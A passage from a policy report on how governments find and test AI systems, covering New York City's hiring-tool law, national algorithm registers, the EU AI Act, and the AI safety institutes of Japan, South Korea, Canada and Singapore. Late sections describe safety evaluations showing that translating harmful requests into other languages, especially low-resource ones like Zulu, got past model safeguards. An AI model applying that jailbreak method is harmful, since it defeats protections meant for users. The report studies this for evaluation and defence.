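The department got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, says the mayor has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical abilities, and that a new research and analytics division will help with complex investigations that rely on data. Algorithmic decision-making is among the department's priorities, but so are subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised prices, so hiring tools may get only a small part of the new capacity.

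A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026)). The bill is still in committee. A portal would have helped the callers whom 311 misdirected, but not the applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

Another measure has already become law, but it only orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring (New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)). It does not change private employers' duties.

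### Governments that register their own algorithms

New York City also has trouble finding the algorithms its own agencies use. The annual list it publishes contained a record number of tools in March 2026. But the State Comptroller's follow-up audit found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own systems, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

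The City Council voted in November 2025 to create an oversight office for these systems (*City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office*, 2025). The office was due by June 2026. In August, City Hall said the budget included six posts for the office, but it had announced nothing about the office's work.

National governments have run into the same problem. The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. In Britain, public bodies describe their tools on a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central government departments have had to use since 2024. In the United States, a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for defence and intelligence.

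| Register | Who decides what to enter | Who has checked it | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Each public body | The Netherlands Court of Audit, in 2024 | 433 AI systems in central government, about 5% of them in the register |
| United Kingdom | Each department | Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in 2025 | 33 published records by January 2025 |
| US federal inventories | Each agency, following White House instructions | The Government Accountability Office, in 2023 | About 1,200 uses at 20 agencies; 15 of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries |

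None of these checks was routine. The gaps became known because national auditors or members of parliament took an interest. The official body that runs each register or collects its entries depends on what public bodies choose to send.

The Dutch figure is the most useful, because the Court of Audit asked 70 organisations what AI systems they used and compared the answers with the register. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which about 22 were registered. Registration was not yet compulsory and the total included experiments, so the gap is less serious than it looks. The count is incomplete, because an organisation that had forgotten a system, or did not think of it as AI, would have left it out of its answer to the auditors too.

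In Britain, journalists and campaigners did much of the searching for undeclared tools. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory, although public bodies had signed dozens of contracts for AI and algorithmic services. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had by then built its own register of more than 40 government tools, relying heavily on freedom of information requests. Neither could force a department to disclose a tool, but a department could not easily deny a published contract.

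The American auditors mostly checked the quality of what agencies had declared. They also found entries that did not belong, including one of the two cybersecurity uses they examined in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, which was not AI. A long inventory can therefore omit AI uses and include entries that are not AI, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how complete it is.

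### The EU's database and its national inspectors

The EU's AI Act will put hiring tools in a public register. It treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, along with systems for uses such as credit scoring and school admissions. Providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them, and public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. Private employers do not have to register their use, so applicants will be able to learn from the database that a tool is on the market but not which companies use it.

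The EU AI Act handles claims of exemption better than Local Law 144 does. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the provider must still register the system and keep a written assessment. An inspector can then find the claim and dispute it, whereas in New York an employer's decision that the law does not cover its tool leaves no public record. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop this registration requirement to reduce paperwork, but national governments wanted to keep it.

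The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the EU deferred them to December 2027, so nobody can yet use the database to find an undeclared hiring tool.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, will do most of the searching. They can demand a system's documentation and training data, inspect premises without warning and buy products under a cover identity. They can also fine a provider that wrongly called its system exempt to avoid the rules.

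Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, and many missed the deadline. Those that acted chose different arrangements. Spain had already created a dedicated AI agency, Italy divided the work between its digital and cybersecurity agencies, and Ireland named 15 existing regulators. Under the Irish approach, people who know the sector oversee each system, but it also requires finding AI expertise for 15 organisations.

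Finding out whether a country has named an authority is much easier than finding out whether anyone there is ready to inspect an AI system. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish those reports. A member state can therefore be listed as having an authority while employing nobody who could recognise an undeclared system.

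### Five ways to look

The cases so far offer five main ways of finding systems that nobody declared.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Systems whose effects people notice and know how to report | Systems that people do not know they have encountered |
| Random sampling, with power to demand answers | How common undeclared systems are | Rare cases; organisations that lie |
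| Procurement records | Tools that a public body bought, with the supplier and date | Tools built in-house, free tools, and AI features added to software it already had; most private purchases |
| Web searches | Public products, posted notices, customers that vendors name in their marketing | Internal tools; anything visible only to applicants |
| Whistleblowers | Secret use, withheld audits, false records | Systems that insiders think are lawful, or are afraid to report |

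Complaints are the cheapest method but the worst one to rely on alone, because they work best when the harm is visible. Users can report a chatbot's offensive output, and China's removal campaigns draw on such reports. But a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, not whether an automated tool contributed to it.

An official could compare a year's government software contracts with the public register and ask about every tool missing from it. This needs no new law and little technical skill. For private employers, the closest equivalent to these contracts would be vendors' customer lists. The Comptroller's auditors tried something similar when they searched discrimination cases and consumer complaints for vendors and employers that might fall under Local Law 144.

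Random sampling is the only one of the five that can show how widespread a problem is. Suppose the New York department picked 100 of the city's larger employers at random, whether or not they had published anything, and required them to disclose which hiring tools they used and how. If 10% of such employers had an undeclared tool, the sample would almost certainly include some of them, and would put the rate at roughly 10%, give or take six percentage points. The department, which has said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, could then publish an estimate instead.

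Sampling is a poor way to find rare breaches. If only 1% of employers had an undeclared tool, a sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. Finding one company's secret system usually depends on a report from someone who already knows about it, which is why the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

In New York, some auditors know of bias audits that their clients paid for and then kept private. Local Law 144 does not require the auditors to report this. *Null Compliance* recommends that employers publish their audits in a common repository. If auditors had to file the reports there themselves, an employer could no longer hide a bad result by leaving it off its website.

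## Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore: light duties and small institutes

New York City's consumer department lacked the staff and expertise to enforce one narrow law on hiring tools. Some national governments have a similar shortage and much broader rules to apply. Japan and South Korea have passed general AI laws with small penalties or none, while Canada and Singapore rely mainly on voluntary measures. Many of the most capable models used in these countries come from American companies, and a small foreign institute has little power over them.

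| Country | Main instrument | Penalty | Testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None | AI Safety Institute, with about 30 staff in late 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), deferred for at least a year | AI Safety Institute, with six technical evaluators |
| Canada | Voluntary code for generative AI, 2023 | None | Canadian AI Safety Institute, with C$50 million over five years |
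| Singapore | AI Verify and voluntary trials with private testers | None | AI Safety Institute, based at a university |

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan wrote its AI Promotion Act mainly to encourage the technology. Under Article 7, businesses are to make active use of AI and "must cooperate" with government measures, in Japanese Law Translation's English version, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025). The act does not define cooperation, so it would be hard to show that a company had failed to cooperate.

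Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government analyses cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, then gives companies guidance or advice or takes "other necessary measures". Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the Prime Minister and the rest of the cabinet, request documents from public bodies. It can also ask anyone else to cooperate when it finds this particularly necessary. But a company that refuses faces no fine, so the government cannot compel it to cooperate.

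The government can apply pressure through publicity instead. A lawyers' guide, Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, says it may issue guidance and publicly disclose relevant information. Japanese companies have long followed informal guidance from ministries, which makes this pressure more effective. A foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo has less reason to comply.

Japan's government has made requests to at least two foreign companies. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyrights after the company's video generator, Sora 2, produced clips resembling well-known anime characters. In January 2026 it asked X to stop Grok from making sexualised images of real people. Anyone who used the products could see both problems, so officials did not need to test a model or inspect records to find them. Britain's Ofcom responded to the same Grok images with a formal investigation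 that could end in a fine.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government technology agency. It coordinates testing methods among ministries and has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming, but it does not enforce the act. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to double its staff soon and said the eventual aim was about 200, to match the British institute.

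Six months later the government was already revising its national AI plan, partly because of the hacking ability of models such as Claude Mythos. In the draft, it promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Japan would still need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

### South Korea's small fines

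South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, is closer to the EU's AI Act. It has applied since 22 January 2026 and imposes three main sets of duties. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. Developers of the most advanced systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety accidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

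The labelling duty is fairly concrete, but the other two are broad. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, analyses the act and its guidelines in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park finds that the ministry's checklist for high-impact AI prescribes general procedures without adapting them to particular uses. The same list covers a self-driving car and a hiring tool, although an inspector would need different evidence for each.

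The safety duty applies to very few systems. A system must have used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, the threshold California also uses. It must use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or rights. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, and only a few American ones probably had. The duty therefore fell on companies whose staff and records were mostly abroad.

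The ministry investigates suspected breaches and can order a company to correct or suspend what it is doing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about a fiftieth of California's maximum of $1 million. According to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, only three breaches can lead to one:

- failing to give users advance notice of AI;
- failing to appoint a local representative, which applies to foreign companies above a certain size;
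- disobeying a corrective order.

Neglecting a safety assessment is not on this list. If a developer never assessed its model's risks, the ministry would have to discover this and issue an order, and could fine the developer only if it ignored the order. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the order would matter far more than the fine, especially if the order suspended a service.

The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In that period it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The grace period will last until at least late January 2027, and the ministry does not appear to have announced any investigation under the act so far. An incident like the break-in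 at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have met the ministry's test for an investigation.

A grace period is reasonable for a new law that companies find confusing, and the ministry has opened a confidential help desk. But companies have less reason to keep good records when they know officials are unlikely to ask for them. The ministry also loses a year in which its staff could have learned from real cases.

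In August 2026 the South Korean government added national AI ethics principles, which have no legal force. According to *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), the government plans to follow them with checklists that organisations complete themselves. These would be self-reports unless someone else examined them.

### The job applicant whom the Korean act overlooks

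Companies decide for themselves whether their AI counts as high-impact. They can ask the ministry to confirm their decision but do not have to, so the ministry may never hear of a company that wrongly decides it is exempt. New York City has the same problem with employers that say its hiring law does not cover them.

The ministry has narrowed the category, which makes exemption easier. Its guidelines generally exclude systems in which a person makes the final decision. Fully automated hiring is covered, for example, but software that ranks candidates for a recruiter may not be. The ministry said that few current uses fell into the category, apart from highly automated self-driving cars.

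The guidelines also narrow whom the act protects. Park gives the example of a developer that makes a hiring tool, a start-up that resells it, and an employer that uses it to assess a job applicant. The EU's AI Act protects the applicant by placing duties on both the developer and the employer. The Korean ministry reads its own law as placing duties on the developer and the reseller to protect the employer, who counts as the "user". The applicant is an "affected person", who appears only in the provision on impact assessments. Companies need only "endeavor" to carry out those assessments, and Park notes that there is no penalty for skipping them.

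A lender that builds its own tool could fall outside the act. At a seminar in November 2026, covered by ZDNet Korea, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that such a lender provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it might conclude that it is not an AI business and need not tell applicants that software assessed them. Kang argued that the law should rule out this reading, but did not argue that the reading was correct. The risk seems real, because the guidelines Park describes exclude companies that use AI internally or sell only the results of using it.

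Park has a stake in this debate because he chaired a subcommittee whose proposals became a model for the government's plan to amend the act. But his example follows from the act's definitions, and Kang independently identified much the same gap.

### Six technical evaluators

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of a state research institute. It started with eight seconded staff and planned to grow to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. By September 2026 only six people were doing technical evaluations, against 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The British figure may include non-technical staff, since Britain's institute lists only "more than 100" technical staff. Even on the lower count, Britain has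 over 16 times as many as South Korea, whose six evaluators equal the number of people METR has placed at Anthropic alone.

Those six evaluators work in an organisation with many other duties. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page lists 11 tasks, including policy research, national security and following global trends. Only two concern evaluations or the equipment for running them.

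South Korea's government plans to spend more on AI safety, but much less than it spends on making AI more powerful. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports that the science ministry's planned 2027 budget includes 27.4 billion won (roughly $18 million) for AI safety and trust, 36% more than in 2026. The same budget contains 6.1 trillion won for AI models, data and computing, 224 times as much. The safety and trust money has to pay for work on deepfakes and ethics as well as testing, so the institute will get only part of it.

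The institute has nevertheless tested models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, and helped the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly evaluate AI before they used it. These organisations had reason to cooperate because they wanted public funding or advice. In an interview with ZDNet Korea in November 2026, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that companies do not invite testers in just because the testers want to come. Kim wants to secure access to unreleased models through diplomacy and new rules. The institute cannot approve or stop a release.

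Kim has also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. This is a sensible priority after the testing accidents of summer 2026.

The institute plans to open a portal, as early as the start of 2027, where the public can report problems found after release. In November the institute and the ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers, which the institute will verify and share with the companies. This is a cheap way to find faulty chatbots, but volunteers cannot see whether a developer followed its safety procedures.

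### Canada's code without a monitor

Canada, like the United States, tried to use a voluntary code as a stopgap until it had a law. In September 2023 it published a code of conduct for advanced generative AI, with commitments on accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. By March 2025 the government counted 46 signatories. They included BlackBerry, IBM, the model developer Cohere and the telecommunications company Telus, but not the largest American developers, such as OpenAI and Google.

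Some of the commitments are more specific than their headings suggest. Developers of systems for public use promise to have third parties audit those systems before release. This promise came three years before the White House accord called for outside auditors, but the code does not specify what the audit must cover or who is qualified to carry it out. Signatories do not have to report on their progress, and the government gave no agency the job of checking whether any of them had commissioned an audit.

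The code was meant to last until Parliament passed an AI and Data Act, but Park notes that the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Cohere's record shows how little signing a commitment guarantees. The company signed the White House commitments, the Canadian code and the Seoul commitments, yet its safety framework came last in SaferAI's grading.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, could help fill the gap but has no authority over the signatories. Its budget of C$50 million over five years is about US$7 million a year, less than CAISI's. Much of its work is research, which academics carry out through the research organisation CIFAR and government scientists through the National Research Council. The institute can study how to test a model and take part in tests abroad, but it needs a company's permission to see anything that is not public.

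### Singapore's paired trials

Singapore has put more effort into helping companies test their own products. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software. A company answers questions about its procedures and runs technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness, and the software produces a report. AI Verify does not set a pass mark or certify that a system is safe. If the company runs the tests alone, the result is a more systematic self-report.

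In February 2025 the government and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the software, brought in outsiders through the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairs examined working applications, such as customer chatbots and tools for summarising documents, instead of the general models underneath. The foundation published four main lessons that May:

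- Testers have to work out which risks matter for the particular use. A tool that summarises medical notes can do harm by leaving out an allergy, which a general test of offensive language would never reveal.
- Suitable test data rarely exists in advance, so testers have to create realistic and difficult cases.
- Checking only the final answer can miss the cause of an error. Testers also need to examine intermediate steps, such as which documents the application retrieved.
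- A second AI model can grade large numbers of answers, but people have to check that its grades are reliable.

The pilot is good evidence that private firms can test applications when the customer cooperates, but little evidence about compliance. Participants volunteered, so organisations with something to hide could stay away, and the published lessons are more about testing methods than about which products failed. Singapore made the pilot a permanent programme in July 2025, and companies can still decline to join.

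A market of competent testers would also help governments that later want to require tests. In South Korea, Kim similarly argued that the institute cannot carry out every evaluation and should help specialist firms to grow. Someone who can judge whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals may know little about whether a chatbot is addictive for teenagers.

### One test in ten languages

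Small institutes can also share the work. Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reported that Britain was about to take over its leadership and that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

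The network's early 2025 exercise on languages shows how the members divide the work. Singapore led it, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports the results. The testers checked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so they did not need a developer's permission.

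They took requests in English from five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They translated these into nine other languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Both models answered them. An AI model and people who knew the languages each graded the answers.

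Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, though the gap varied with the language and the kind of harm. The AI grader was also less reliable in some languages than in others. An institute that relied only on automatic grading could therefore report that a model was safe in a language where the grader had missed harmful answers. The participants also found that literal translations could lose the intended meaning of a request, and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

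No single member could easily have done this. Even the British institute, which has many engineers, would have had to find people to judge answers in Telugu and Kiswahili. But the exercise covered two models that anyone could download, and its results do not necessarily apply to closed models such as Claude or GPT. The network cannot require a developer to provide a model, and joining it gives members no additional legal power.

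Members have since moved on to agents, which are harder to test because an agent's actions can do harm even when its words look harmless. South Korea's institute has worked with Singapore's on a study of agent safety. Kim also wants countries to align their methods so that they can accept one another's results, which would spare companies repeating similar tests in each market.

### Countries with no testing body

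Most countries do not belong to the network, which covers 35 countries when the 26 EU states that are not among its nine national members are included. Kenya is the only one in Africa. Membership is an imperfect measure of capacity, since India and China have set up AI safety bodies outside the network, while Australia and Kenya joined it before they had dedicated institutes. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, similarly found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. That figure measures participation rather than the number of evaluators, but a government absent from all seven is unlikely to have a well-staffed testing team.

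Such countries have good reason to rely on tests done elsewhere. A model that can break into a company's network in a British simulation can probably do the same to a company in Peru, so repeating the test in Lima would use scarce money and experts to learn almost nothing new. Smaller states can also use free software such as AI Verify or the British institute's Inspect, and evaluations that other governments publish, including CAISI's reports on Chinese open models.

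However, they can rely only on results they are allowed to see. The British institute and the White House both keep much of their testing confidential, and even Britain temporarily lost early access to new American models in autumn 2026. A country with no institute has less to offer in exchange for access, and may have no staff who can judge whether a foreign report is sound.

Foreign tests may also leave out local languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation drew a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. Developers have had three years to improve their safeguards, and the network's exercise found a much smaller gap. But that exercise covered ten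 languages out of several thousand, and developers have little commercial reason to test languages with few paying customers.

Local uses are even harder to test from abroad. A general evaluation could show that a model is fluent in Kiswahili, but not whether a Kenyan clinic's chatbot gives advice that fits the medicines the clinic stocks. In Singapore's pilot, even specialists had to build new test cases for each application. People who know the clinic are better placed to write those cases than an institute in London. They can test the public product without the developer's consent, and would need a few trained testers and native speakers more than a supercomputer.
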